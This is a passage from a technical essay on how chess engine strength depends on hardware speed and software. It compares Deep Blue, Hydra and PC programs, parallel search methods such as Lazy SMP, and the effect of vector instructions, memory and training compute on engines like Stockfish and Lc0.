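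At the same conference, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, planned with a different rule. Like Levy and Newborn, they counted 200 points and a sixfold increase in speed for each extra ply, which works out to 257 points per tenfold increase. Deep Thought was about 350 points weaker than Kasparov, and they allowed another 200 because he had studied its games. To make up 550 points, they wanted three more plies:

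700,000 × 6³ ≈ 150 million positions per second

By Tan's rule, the machine would have needed to search 390 million positions per second to match a well-prepared Kasparov. Deep Blue reached 200 million. At that speed, the designers' rule predicts a machine 80 rating points stronger than him, while Tan's rule predicts one 60 points weaker.

Kasparov's rating provides a common reference point for three machines from the same team:

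| Machine | Positions per second | Strength relative to Kasparov | Gain per tenfold increase from the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1989 | 700,000 | −350 | |
| Deep Thought 2, 1995 | 3 to 5 million | −200 | 176 to 237 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | +60 | 143 to 162 |

From the first machine to the last, ratings rose by an average of 167 points per tenfold increase, a little below Tan's rule. But the last rating comes from six games and has a margin of error of about 200 points either way, so the average could be anywhere from about 85 to 250.

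Like the regression on 31 programs, the calculation counts gains from other improvements as gains from speed, so the true gain from speed was probably lower. Deep Thought 2 had completely new software and more chess knowledge in its processors, and the Deep Blue chips had far more chess knowledge still.

In two other comparisons, the program stayed the same or nearly so. In the 1970s, according to Hsu and colleagues in 1995, the program Chess 4.5 played at the level of a strong amateur on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. This was more than one rating class, or 200 points, above its level on its regular machine, which was ten times slower. Twenty years later, a small version of Deep Blue called Deep Blue Jr. used several chess chips in one workstation. It scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project, which Hsu converts to a rating of just over 2700. The complete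 machine's performance against Kasparov was 2875. If Deep Blue Jr. had 16 chips, as many as each processor in the complete machine could control, then 30 times as many chips added up to 175 points, or about 120 per tenfold increase. (The gain per tenfold increase in useful speed was probably higher, since 480 chips don't search 30 times as effectively as 16.)

So Tan's rule seems about right for an amateur-level program but too generous near the world champion's level. The designers' rule was even more optimistic. In 1995 they thought eight chips could conceivably match an unprepared Kasparov if they optimized the system well.

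Still, the gains from speed shrank less than Belle's matches against itself had suggested. HiTech and Deep Thought both played well above the strength that Belle's results predicted for their speed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these machines were designed for higher speeds, while Belle was not, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge. They also note that selective search worked poorly on slow computers, but that every top program used it heavily by the late 1980s. If they are right, Belle's self-play matches underestimated the value of speed because its program was not tuned for higher speeds. Comparisons between successive machines include the benefit of such tuning, which could equally count as a software gain.

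In 1990 the HiTech and Deep Thought teams disagreed about how strong faster machines would become. Hans Berliner's group, which had built HiTech, concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The Deep Thought team, according to Regan, projected a rating of 3400 for a search of 14 or 15 plies. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts, but it was not a proper test of either because it had more chess knowledge than Deep Thought and a basic search of only about 12 plies.

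### Why a position on a chip is not a position on a PC

The faulty chip, which searched at about the speed of a PC program, won all ten of its games against two of the top commercial programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 percent confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. After another 30 games, some with Deep Blue Jr., the chips had scored 95 percent, a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. Hsu warned that these figures did not reflect real playing strength, because the PC programs had serious positional weaknesses that the chips exploited repeatedly. Still, the ten games at similar speed are good evidence that something other than speed helped the chip.

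One likely reason is that the chip evaluated each position more thoroughly. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position. The Pentium Pro had only about 500 to 1,300 clock cycles for each position it searched, so its programmers must have left out most of those calculations.

This does not make one chip position equal to 30 or 80 PC positions. In 1995 the designers estimated 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for an earlier version of the chip. Depending on the estimate, Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second correspond to about half a trillion or 8 trillion instructions per second. A software engine would also not carry out all of these instructions. The chip works out every possible capture at once just to select one, because this takes no extra time, but a programmer would look for a shortcut.

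The chip's positions were also less useful for other reasons. According to Hsu, 60 to 90 percent of the positions in a 12-ply search that considers every move are out of balance by more than a pawn, because so many of the moves are terrible. A selective engine skips many of those positions. The chip also had no transposition table. Its four parts were the move generator, the evaluation function, the search control and a record of moves for detecting repetitions. The 1995 plan for the final system had included up to four boards of memory for a hardware hash table.

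### The price of a fixed design

A PC programmer can change the search and start test games the same day. In Deep Blue, such a change was easy only in the part of the search that ran on ordinary processors. Some experiments had suggested that the machine would play significantly better if it continued its search extensions down to the quiescence search, but Hsu considered it too risky to put these extensions on the chip in the time available. For the 1997 version, he added circuits that let the chip skip some irrelevant moves in the last few plies, but only as part of a major revision of the chip.

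Better pruning could have saved much of the work in the chips' four-ply searches. In Hsu's description, four plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, a branching factor of 5.6. With a branching factor of 2, they would multiply it by only 16, and later engines got below 2 by using late move reductions. The software could prune heavily near the root and spare the chips whole searches, but within each four-ply search the chips had to follow rules Hsu had fixed when he designed them.

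Software could change the weight of each positional feature, and the team did so between games in 1997. The chip also had a connection for an external circuit that could recognize new features, though nobody used it in the match. Earlier machines lacked more basic functions. The circuits of the first ChipTest ignored castling and repeated positions because Hsu had only seven weeks to prepare the machine for a tournament, so a host computer had to handle both in the early plies.

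Custom chips also took a long time to make. Hsu spent six months designing his first move generator and waited another four for working copies. The complete Deep Blue chip took over three years. At Hyatt's rate of ten doublings in fifteen years, ordinary computers become four times faster in three years, so a new chip had lost part of its lead before it played a game. Delays reduced the lead further. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues expected their next machine to play in 1992 and search a billion positions per second. Deep Blue first played in 1996, and the 1997 version sustained a fifth of that speed.

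Hydra's designers avoided part of the problem by using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They could add an evaluation term or pruning rule by reconfiguring the chips instead of making new ones. As in Deep Blue, ordinary processors searched near the root and the special chips near the leaves. Each FPGA searched about 5 million positions per second, twice as many as a Deep Blue chip. With 32 FPGAs, Hydra was 17 times as fast as with one, searching about 85 million positions per second.

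### How PC programs overtook the machines

Hydra began competing in 2002. Wikipedia's *Hydra (chess)* reports that Ulf Lorenz, one of the machine's designers, estimated its rating at above 3000, which would have put it well ahead of Deep Blue. But PC programs were already getting similar results. In the contests between humans and computers at Bilbao in 2004 and 2005, Hydra scored 6.5 points from eight games, while the PC programs Fritz and Junior scored 5.5 and 4.5, though eight games each are too few to show which was strongest.

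There is no exact date when PC programs overtook the machines with special chips. By hippke's estimate, engines on PCs of the time reached Kasparov's 1997 level in about 2006. That year, Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, and CCRL's top-rated engine, Rybka 1.1, was rated 2892 on a 2.4 GHz Athlon. Later versions of Rybka passed 3100 on the same hardware. Because CCRL and human ratings use different scales, these figures show at most that PC programs drew level with Deep Blue around 2006 and with Hydra within a few years after that.

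They did so while searching far fewer positions. In 1997 Deep Blue was 600 to 1,400 times as fast as a PC, a lead of 9 to 10.5 doublings. Judging by clock speed alone, the Athlon was 13 times as fast as the Pentium Pro, or 3.7 doublings. By Hyatt's higher estimate, which counts extra processor cores, PCs gained six doublings in nine years. Faster processors therefore closed between a third and two thirds of the gap, and software had to supply the equivalent of three to seven doublings. Software may have contributed more than this, because PC programs also had to make up for the richer evaluation on Deep Blue's chips, or less, because Deep Blue could not turn all of its 200 million positions per second into useful depth.

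Selective search was an important part of the software gain, but probably not all of it. Crafty lost 120 points without late move reductions and the null move. That equals only 1.5 to 2 doublings in speed, at 60 to 80 points each, although removal tests can understate what a technique is worth. Rybka was also far stronger than Crafty, which used both techniques, so it must have had other advantages. Ordinary processors also helped programmers in a way that clock speeds don't measure. Regan writes that bitboards on 64-bit processors reduced the advantage of special hardware.

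Phones depended on software even more. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, a smartphone version of the engine Hiarcs, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament. Regan's method, which rates the moves themselves, put its play at 2905, plus or minus 165, compared with 2850, plus or minus 190, for Deep Blue in 1997. Silver's 2013 phone ran at a fiftieth of the speed of the desktop in his test. If the desktop searched 10 million positions per second, the phone searched about 200,000, a thousandth of Deep Blue's figure. A phone from 2009 was presumably slower still. The comparison is loose, since Pocket Fritz faced much weaker opponents than Kasparov, but it suggests that better software can make up for ten doublings of search speed.

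Desktop PCs still searched fewer positions per second than Deep Blue in 2021, when hippke measured 78 million for Stockfish on a 16-core processor. Hsu estimated in 1999 that a single custom chip with a new design and a newer manufacturing process would search about 30 million positions per second. He thought such a chip might let a desktop PC beat the world champion, a level that PC programs reached without it.

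## What adding processors buys

Deep Blue got most of its speed from running many chips at once. Since the mid-2000s, ordinary computers have likewise gained much of their speed from more processor cores. Doubling the cores usually strengthens an engine less than doubling its thinking time. The difference depends on how well the program divides the search among the cores.

### Branches that one processor would skip

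Alpha-beta pruning is hard to run in parallel because every cutoff depends on a score the engine has already found. In the small tree with moves A, B and C, one processor needed only six evaluations because it already had A's score when it turned to B and C. If three processors start on the three moves at once, none of them has that score, so together they evaluate all nine positions. They finish in the time of three evaluations, which is only twice as fast as one processor.

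The waste is much larger in a deep tree. Suppose the tree is eight plies deep, with 35 moves in every position and the best move always searched first. One processor evaluates 3.0 million positions. If 35 processors each take one of White's moves and share no scores, each evaluates 1.54 million positions, or 54 million in total. The search is only 1.9 times as fast as with one processor.

Leiserson (2018), in *Speculative Parallelism & Leiserchess*, calls this speculative parallelism, meaning that a program starts work in parallel that it might never have done serially. With T(N) as the time that N processors take for the same search, the usual measures are

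speedup = T(1)/T(N)

efficiency = speedup/N

The 35 processors have an efficiency of less than 6 percent. All of that loss is search overhead, the extra nodes that a parallel search visits. Real programs also lose time when processors wait for each other's results, and when they exchange data or compete for memory. Such losses are common in all kinds of software. Bakhvalov (2024) names shared cache and synchronization between threads as frequent causes. (A thread is a stream of instructions, and normally each core runs one.) Waiting and communication reduce the number of nodes per second, while search overhead increases the number of nodes needed:

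speedup = (increase in nodes per second)/(increase in nodes needed)

For the 35 processors that is 35/18, or 1.9.

### Four ways to share a tree

Feldmann, Monien and colleagues (1989) introduced the Young Brothers Wait method to reduce search overhead. One processor searches the first move in a position, and others may join in on the remaining moves only after it has finished. Leiserson explains in a lecture that this works because, in a perfectly ordered tree, the engine has to search either one move in a position or all of them. If the first move doesn't cause a cutoff, the rest probably won't either, so it is fairly safe to divide them among processors. Because real move ordering is imperfect, the second move sometimes causes a cutoff while other processors are searching the third and fourth, and the engine has to discard their work.

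The same group later reported that its program Zugzwang ran 126 times as fast on 256 processors as on one. The processors were busy about 83 percent of the time, so searching extra nodes and communication must account for most of the shortfall from a 256-fold speedup.

Kuszmaul (1994), in *Synchronized MIMD Computing*, used a related method in the program StarTech. After the first move, StarTech's processors check in parallel whether any other move could beat it, and only a move that passes this cheap test gets a full search. Kuszmaul found that the running time on P processors was approximately

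T = 1.02·W/P + 1.5·C + 4.3 seconds

Here W is the total work, and C is the time the longest chain of dependent steps takes. If W is 10,000 seconds and C is 20, the search takes 194 seconds on 64 processors and 54 seconds on 512, so eight times the processors make it only 3.6 times as fast. Even with unlimited processors, it would take 34 seconds.

In 1997, Hyatt published Dynamic Tree Splitting (DTS), the method used in Cray Blitz. A processor that runs out of work examines what the busy processors are searching and joins one of them at a position where all the moves probably need searching. Hyatt (2002) gives speedups for 24 positions from a single tournament game. With 16 processors, they averaged 11.1 but ranged from 6.0 to 15.3.

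A rival programmer disputed the table because its times and node counts could be calculated from the speedups. In *Let's talk about fraud* (2004), Hyatt confirmed that he had calculated them that way after a disk crash destroyed the original logs, but insisted that he had measured the speedups. The node counts are therefore not evidence of search overhead, and nobody can check the speedups against the logs.

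Weill (1996) presented ABDADA, which coordinates the processors through the transposition table. When a processor starts searching a position, it marks the entry as busy, and other processors defer that position and try other moves first. Shawul's *ABDADA speedup results* reports an average speedup of 1.64 on two processors, with 47 percent more nodes searched. When the two threads shared the table without marking entries, the speedup was 1.19, with 96 percent more nodes searched.

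Lazy SMP avoids nearly all of this coordination. (SMP stands for symmetric multiprocessing, in which several processors share one memory.) Every thread searches the same tree from the current position, and the threads share only the transposition table, where a result stored by one thread can save the others work. Slight differences in timing lead the threads into different branches, and programmers often add more variation. In *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*, Peter Österlund describes an early version for his engine Texel, in which half of the helper threads searched one ply deeper than the main thread.

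| Method | Program | Processors | Speedup | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Brothers Wait | Zugzwang | 256 | 126 | 49% |
| Dynamic Tree Splitting | Cray Blitz | 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| Dynamic Tree Splitting | Cray Blitz | 16 | 11.1 | 69% |
| ABDADA | Shawul's engine | 2 | 1.64 | 82% |
| Shared table only | Shawul's engine | 2 | 1.19 | 59% |

These figures come from different machines and sets of positions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They all measure how much faster the engine completes a given search, a misleading measure for Lazy SMP.

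### Why depth misjudges Lazy SMP

The programmer of the engine Demolito, who posts as lucasart, measured Lazy SMP both ways. With four threads, Demolito reached a given depth only 1.79 times as fast as with one. In very fast games against itself, however, the four-thread version was 190 rating points stronger. A speedup of 1.79 is 0.84 doublings, so if reaching the same depth sooner had been the only benefit, a doubling would have been worth 226 points. If four threads were instead as good as four times the thinking time, a doubling would have been worth 95, which is far more plausible for such fast games. (lucasart chose shallow, varied openings to reduce draws and thought that the gain might shrink to about 100 points under rating-list conditions.)

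This is probably because extra threads make the search wider as well as faster. They store results for moves that the main thread would have pruned or searched less deeply, so a search to the same nominal depth makes fewer mistakes. Another forum test compared engines at a fixed depth, where speed cannot help. The engine Cheng still played 66 points better with eight threads than with one, with a margin of error of about 38.

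Larry Kaufman commented in *SMP SF Formula* (2021) that depth tests fail badly for almost every engine of the previous five years. Testers therefore play matches instead.

Österlund compared two methods in Texel by playing matches and found ABDADA 8 to 18 points stronger than Lazy SMP on 2 to 40 cores, with no clear trend as cores were added. In other engines, Lazy SMP seems to have been the better choice. Kai Laskos recalled in the same thread that Stockfish, while it used Young Brothers Wait, beat Komodo on one core but lost badly to it on 16 to 32 cores. After Stockfish switched to Lazy SMP, it beat Komodo on many cores too. These were tournament results, and other parts of both engines changed in the meantime. Corbit guessed that the switch itself added fewer than 10 points.

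### Trading threads for time

A match can measure speedup directly if one side has more threads and the other has more time. fastgm, in *Stockfish 8*, gave one thread five minutes per game plus 3 seconds per move, and two threads half as much. If two threads were as good as double the time, the match would have been even. The single thread won by 6 points, plus or minus 5. Laskos estimated from tests with Komodo that doubling the time is worth 90 points, so 6 points is 0.067 of a doubling. The two threads were therefore equivalent to one thread running 2^(1 − 0.067) = 1.91 times as fast. Four threads with a quarter of the time lost by 18 points, again plus or minus 5, which gives a speedup of 3.52.

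Another poster noticed that both results fit Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

With p = 0.955 and four threads, the predicted speedup is 1/(0.045 + 0.239) = 3.52. For 8, 16 and 32 threads, it is 6.1, 9.6 and 13.4. The speedup can never exceed 1/0.045, or about 22, however many threads the engine has.

The fit is less exact than it looks. The margin of error in the four-thread match alone allows a 32-thread speedup anywhere from about 11 to 16. Very little of the work in Lazy SMP is truly serial, because the threads hardly ever wait for each other. The missing 4.5 percent is mostly nodes that didn't help, and there is no reason to expect that share to stay the same under all conditions.

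The Stockfish project measured the efficiency of parallel search by limiting nodes instead of time and adjusting the limits until a search with many threads was as strong as a search with one. The number of extra nodes needed grew with the number of threads but shrank as the search got longer. With a budget of 240 million nodes per game plus 2.4 million per move, which is still a very fast game for 64 threads, 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes as one. If the node rate scales perfectly, that is a speedup of 32, whereas Amdahl's law with p = 0.955 predicts 17. For the longest computer tournaments, the project extrapolates to an efficiency of 80 percent or more with over 300 threads, though it calls this a leap of faith.

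### Eight threads against eight times the time

Older tests by the project show why it matters how one expresses efficiency. In short games, Stockfish with eight threads beat Stockfish with one thread by 327 points. It then lost by 66 points to one thread with eight times as much time. Adding the two gaps suggests that eight times the time was worth 393 points, and the project calculates

327/(327 + 66) = 83 percent

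In long games, the project measured the value of extra time directly, in the 1,000-game match that gave 218 points:

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 8 threads | 327 ± 15 | 179 ± 14 |
| Gain from 8 times the time | 393 (the sum of two matches) | 218 ± 16 |
| Share of the rating gain | 83% | 82% |
| Gain per doubling of time | 131 | 73 |
| Equivalent speedup | 5.6 | 5.5 |

The 83 percent is a share of the rating points, not a speedup efficiency. Multiplying the time by eight doubles it three times, and 83 percent of three doublings is 2.5, or a speedup of 5.6. The efficiency in the usual sense is therefore 70 percent. The difference would be greater with more threads. With 64 threads, the same 83 percent of the rating gain would correspond to a speedup of 32 and an efficiency of 50 percent.

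Even the 5.6 is probably a little high, because it is calculated as if every doubling were worth 131 points. Later doublings tend to be worth less, so the 66-point loss probably represents more than half a doubling. The result is close to Kaufman's rule of thumb in *SMP SF Formula*, where he wrote that eight threads used to be worth about five times as much thinking time and that six times would be very good.

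The two columns also separate two losses. The extra threads waste some of their nodes, and Stockfish lost about 17 or 18 percent of the possible gain this way at both time limits (though the figure for long games could be off by nine percentage points either way). Extra nodes also add fewer points when the engine already searches many. The gain from eight threads fell by almost half between short and long games, and this second loss explains nearly all of that fall.

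### From one thread to 128

In 2020 fastgm, in *Elo gain by core doubling*, doubled the number of threads seven times on a 64-core AMD Threadripper. Komodo 14 and Stockfish 11 each played 3,000 short games against themselves at every step. The margins below are 95 percent intervals calculated from the wins, draws and losses, and the node rates are those of the two sides in each match:

| Threads | Komodo 14 gained | Increase in its node rate | Stockfish 11 gained | Increase in its node rate | Stockfish's points per doubling of nodes |
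|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 78 ± 7 | 1.99 | 91 ± 8 | 1.98 | 92 |
| 2 to 4 | 74 ± 7 | 1.96 | 81 ± 7 | 1.93 | 85 |
| 4 to 8 | 59 ± 6 | 1.91 | 66 ± 7 | 1.89 | 72 |
| 8 to 16 | 43 ± 6 | 1.81 | 49 ± 6 | 1.78 | 59 |
| 16 to 32 | 25 ± 5 | 1.73 | 46 ± 6 | 1.73 | 58 |
| 32 to 64 | 33 ± 5 | 1.96 | 47 ± 6 | 1.90 | 51 |
| 64 to 128 | 4 ± 5 | 1.53 | 14 ± 6 | 1.50 | 24 |

Part of the decline comes from the node rate, which rose by only 73 percent when the threads doubled from 16 to 32. This helps explain why Komodo gained less from that step than from the next. Adjusted for node rate, Stockfish's gain falls steadily from 92 points to 51 over the first six steps.

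That remaining fall comes from both wasted nodes and the lower value of extra nodes, and fastgm played no games with extra time that could separate the two. More frequent draws explain some of the fall. Between the first step and the sixth, Stockfish's draws rose from 59 to 76 percent, while its wins per loss fell only from 4.3 to 3.5. The two engines are also not quite comparable, because Stockfish 11 by default used a setting called contempt, which makes an engine avoid draws and, as one reader pointed out, can enlarge such gains. Komodo's contempt was set to zero.

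The last step, from 64 to 128 threads, used hyperthreading, in which two threads share one core, instead of adding cores. Stockfish gained 14 points even though its average depth fell slightly, another sign that extra threads widen the search. The gains from hyperthreading were also small on an ordinary desktop. In *Diminishing returns and hyperthreading*, a second thread on one core added 14 ± 6 points to Stockfish 8, and going from four to eight threads on four cores added 7 ± 5.

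Larger machines still bring gains. *Stockfish and serious hardware* reports that Stockfish was 94 ± 12 points stronger with 384 threads than with 64, or about 36 points per doubling.

Recent versions seem to gain far less. One tester ran Stockfish 18 in fast games in early 2026, with these results:

| Cores | Nodes per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 645,000 | 3814 ± 2 |
| 2 | 1,352,000 | 3826 ± 2 |
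| 4 | 2,674,000 | 3836 ± 2 |

Each doubling added about 10 to 12 points, with a margin of about 3. The engine Reckless gained 12 and 14 points in the same tournament. The node rate scaled perfectly, but the tournament could hardly have shown a large gain, because about 92 percent of the games were drawn. An engine that draws that many games and wins all the others is only 28 points ahead. The tester nevertheless concluded that the old rules about speed and cores no longer held because of neural networks. Draws also limited the measurable gain in an earlier match in *SMP SF Formula*, where Stockfish 14.1 with 60 threads won 6 games and drew 60 against a single thread, a lead of about 32 ± 24 points.

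Kaufman proposed a better test for whether neural networks had made parallel search less effective. Eight threads would play against one thread with five times as much time, first with the network and then without it. If both matches were close to even, parallel search would be as effective as before, and the smaller gains would come from stronger play and more draws. The Stockfish 18 tournament included no such match, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

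### After clock speeds stalled

The clock speed of SSDF's test machines rose 300-fold between 1984 and 2007 but only by half between 2008 and 2020. In the later period, the number of cores doubled from four to eight. Each core also did more work per cycle, but much of the remaining gain was available only to programs that could use several cores.

Multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed overstates the computing power an engine can use, because processors often run at a lower clock speed when more of their cores are busy. On Österlund's 24-core computer, Texel searched about 20 times as many nodes per second with 24 threads as with one, which he thought was close to what the processor's specifications implied. Search overhead reduces the usable computing power further.

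Suppose a new machine has 16 cores, each twice as fast as the single core of an old machine, and a doubling is worth 70 points:

| | Speed compared with the old machine | Doublings | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores multiplied by speed | 32 | 5.0 | 350 |
| Program with parallel search (p = 0.955) | 19 | 4.3 | 298 |
| Program without parallel search | 2 | 1.0 | 70 |

The program with parallel search gains 228 more points from the new machine than the program without parallel search. This difference depends on both the extra cores and the software that uses them, and Don and Hyatt could not agree how to credit this kind of interaction. Measuring the hardware gain with an old single-threaded program leaves these points out. Multiplying cores by clock speed counts them all as hardware, along with 52 points that neither program gains.

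Hyatt made a correction for this when he compared the computers of 1995 and 2010. His rule for Crafty was

speedup = 1 + 0.7 × (N − 1)

Six cores then count as 4.5.

hippke made no such correction when comparing the PCs of 2013 and 2021, although the newer processor had 16 cores instead of four. By Hyatt's rule, the usable increase in speed was about 7.2-fold instead of 7.8-fold, and by the Amdahl fit for Stockfish 8 it was about 5.3-fold. Software's share of the doublings then rises from 63 percent to 64 or 68 percent. The correction is small because both processors already had several cores. For an old program that can use only one core, it would be much larger.

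## How engines and computers were shaped by each other

Extra processor cores strengthen only an engine that can search in parallel. Wider processors, larger memories, vector instructions and graphics cards also help some programs far more than others, and programmers wrote the later engines for machines that had them. Moving such an engine to an old computer can therefore weaken it more than the lower clock speed alone would.

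### Bitboards

A bitboard is a 64-bit number that records where one side's pieces of one kind stand, with a 1 for each occupied square. To find every capture by White's pawns, an engine shifts the pawn bitboard seven places for captures to one side and nine for the other. It then clears any bits that have wrapped around the edge of the board and keeps the squares that hold black pieces. This takes about half a dozen instructions, whether White has one pawn or eight.

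A 32-bit processor has to process each half of the board separately, which takes at least twice as many instructions. The 8-bit 6502 in many early chess computers has to process each row separately and has no multiply instruction. In CCRL's ratings, Rybka gained about 30 points from the move to a 64-bit system. At 60 to 70 points per doubling of speed, that is equivalent to using a computer 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. A bitboard engine would lose that much on a 32-bit machine, while an engine written around arrays would lose little or nothing.

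Newer processors can also count the 1s in a bitboard with a single instruction. The time this saves can be measured with SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of processor benchmarks that includes a version of Stockfish 15. According to SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the engine searches six positions to depth 26 with the handcrafted evaluation, then the same six with the neural network, then five more with the network. In jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026), the counting instruction cut the time for the first task from 47 seconds to 44. The gain is small and limited to engines that count bits.

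### Memory for the transposition table

How much an engine loses with a small transposition table depends on how many positions it searches. Stockfish measured this for version 15.1 at two time limits:

| Table size | Points lost, 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move | Points lost, 240 seconds plus 2.4 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MB | 0 (baseline) | 1 ± 7 |
| 16 MB | −1 ± 13 | 21 ± 7 |
| 8 MB | 11 ± 11 | 32 ± 4 |
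| 4 MB | 22 ± 13 | 52 ± 6 |
| 1 MB | 48 ± 9 | 95 ± 7 |

The baseline for the longer games is 256 MB. With four times as long to search, the engine overwrites a small table sooner and loses about twice as many points. For each thread, the Stockfish project therefore recommends 16 MB for ten-second games, 64 MB for one-minute games and 192 MB for three-minute games.

Old PCs had little memory, but they searched few positions and so needed only a small hash table. At a million nodes per second, Stockfish searches about 1.6 million nodes per move in the one-minute games, and 16 MB was enough, or 10 bytes per node. At that ratio, a 386 searching 1,000 nodes per second for three minutes would search 180,000 nodes and need about 2 MB, which the larger machines of the time could spare. A small table is a bigger handicap when a tester runs an old engine on a fast computer without enlarging it. The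 old engine then seems to gain less from the hardware than it could, and the tester credits too much of the progress to software.

The table also slows the engine, because each lookup goes to an unpredictable place in memory and the processor has to wait for the data. In jia.je's test with the handcrafted evaluation, lookups took 18 percent of the running time. A faster processor clock doesn't shorten that wait unless the memory gets faster too.

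### Vector instructions and NNUE

A vector instruction performs the same operation on many numbers at once. NNUE depends on vector instructions more than any other part of Stockfish does, because it mostly multiplies small whole numbers and adds the results. On recent processors, one instruction can multiply 32 pairs of bytes and add the products to running sums.

jia.je compiled the SPEC version of Stockfish in several ways for one core of an Intel i9-14900K. GCC is a widely used compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and AVX2 is an older set of vector instructions:

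| Compiler and permitted instructions | Handcrafted evaluation | NNUE, same positions |
|---|---|---|
| GCC 14, basic instructions only | 47 s | 77 s |
| GCC 14 with AVX2 | | 50 s |
| GCC 15, basic instructions only | | 49 s |
| GCC 14, everything the processor offers | 43 s | 32 s |

The newer instructions made the engine 1.09 times as fast with the handcrafted evaluation and 2.4 times as fast with NNUE. With basic instructions, the NNUE search took longer than the other one, and with the full set it took less time. (The two evaluations lead to different search trees, so the times don't show which one plays better.)

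Using basic instructions instead of AVX2 slows NNUE by a factor of 1.54, or 0.62 doublings. In fast games, where a doubling of speed adds 100 to 150 points, the engine would lose about 60 to 90 points, most of NNUE's lead when it was introduced. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because SPEC removed the code that Stockfish's programmers had written by hand for particular processors and left the compiler to find a fast method. Even so, the first NNUE versions would have looked much less impressive on a processor from 2000.

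This also weakens EvilNalu's estimate that Stockfish 17.1 would search 350 nodes per second on a 386. The estimate used the speed difference between versions 17.1 and 6 on a modern machine, but a 386 has no vector instructions, so the newer engine would fall much further behind. Even a third of 350 would be above the 100 nodes per second that EvilNalu considered enough to beat any human, but the margin is smaller than it seemed.

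Switching the compiler from GCC 14 to GCC 15 saved slightly more time than AVX2 did, with no change to the engine or the processor. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found in *SPEC CPU2026* that the Stockfish benchmark needs as few as a third of the instructions when compiled with GCC 15 instead of GCC 13. This is a software gain by the usual definitions, although chess programmers had no part in it.

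### Graphics cards and Leela

NNUE runs on the main processor because its network is small. The wiki page *Stockfish NNUE* explains that sending positions to a graphics card would be too slow for the engine. Alpha-beta search also needs the score of one position before it can decide which to search next, so it cannot easily collect a large batch. Lc0 uses a different search that can send many positions to the card together, so it can use a far larger network.

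Without a graphics card, Lc0 loses most of its speed. hippke's comparison found that Lc0 needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, but it leaves out this loss because it counts operations regardless of how the machine performs them. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, hippke wrote that Lc0 gained slightly more than traditional engines from extra computing power and did worse when it had little. hippke suspected that neural networks need a minimum amount of memory, which would make old machines especially unsuitable for them. Another participant suggested testing Lc0 with and without a graphics card, which would measure the loss directly.

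### Pruning and depth

Unlike NNUE, better pruning requires no special hardware. But it saves a larger share of the work in deeper searches, which faster hardware makes practical. In the Stockfish project's searches from the starting position, version 10 needed 6.6 times as many nodes as version 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many at depth 30 and 338 times at depth 49.

Version 17 completes depth 17 and version 10 completes depth 13 when each searches 180,000 nodes, the number a 386 could search in three minutes. At 5 million nodes, which a modern PC can search in a few seconds, they complete depths 28 and 21, so the newer version's lead grows from four plies to seven. These are nominal depths from a single position, so they don't convert into rating points.

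Matches at two speeds give a better test. When Stockfish compared versions 14 and 17, the older version needed about six times as much time to keep up in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. The 16 is an extrapolation, since version 14 never had more than eight times as long and was still behind. The factor could also rise just because extra time is worth less in longer games, so the gap at equal time matters more. The tests included that too:

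| Openings and measure | 10-second games | 1-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, Elo lead | 165 | 164 |
| Balanced, Elo lead | 108 | 72 |
| Unbalanced, pairs won per pair lost | 71 | 162 |
| Balanced, pairs won per pair lost | 36 | 112 |

The last two rows use pairs of games from the same opening with the sides reversed. They leave out tied pairs and count a pair twice if one engine won both games. By this measure, version 17 benefited more from the extra time than version 14. But by Elo, the interaction between software and computing power was zero or negative. Draws, which affect the pair ratio less than Elo, probably explain most of the disagreement. Version 17 also had a newer network, so pruning was only one possible cause of its larger advantage in longer games.

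### Computing power spent during development

Developing Stockfish 15 took a great deal of computing power, because volunteers' computers played roughly one billion games for it. With ten seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move, a 60-move game takes at most 32 seconds, so a billion such games would take up to about 1,000 years on one processor core. If all the games had used the longer one-minute limit, they would have taken up to about 6,000 years.

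At the speed hippke gives for a 75 MHz Pentium, the same short games would take about 160,000 years. A programmer in 1995 could have tested with far fewer nodes per move, but the results would have applied to much weaker play. The Stockfish project calls reliable access to testing resources key to the engine's progress.

Developers use some of the games to tune an engine's settings automatically. The usual method shifts many settings at once by small random amounts and plays the result against a version with the opposite shifts. It then moves the settings slightly toward the winner's and repeats this thousands of times. The tuned settings take up almost no space in the finished program and work on any machine.

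The networks also require computing power to produce their training data. Recent networks are trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, according to the Stockfish 18 announcement. If Lc0 ran its network 800 times for each position, and a graphics card could run it 50,000 times per second, one card would need 51 years to produce the data. These assumptions could make the estimate ten times too high or too low, but no one could have done this much computation in the 1990s.

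Endgame tables, or tablebases, are the oldest example. Computers calculate them backward from the final positions. In Stockfish's tests with a development version of Stockfish 10, tables for up to four pieces added nothing, those for up to five added 9 points, and those for up to six added 20. In longer games the six-piece tables added only 11 points, and newer versions gain even less from them. A 1990s home computer could not fit the six-piece tables on its disk, but leaving them out of a test now makes little difference.

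Tests on slow hardware count tuned settings and network weights as software, because they match only the computing power each engine uses during the game. The settings and weights come with the program, so a user with an old PC would get their full benefit without running the games that produced them. Counting them as software is correct if the aim is to measure how well a modern program plays on an old machine.

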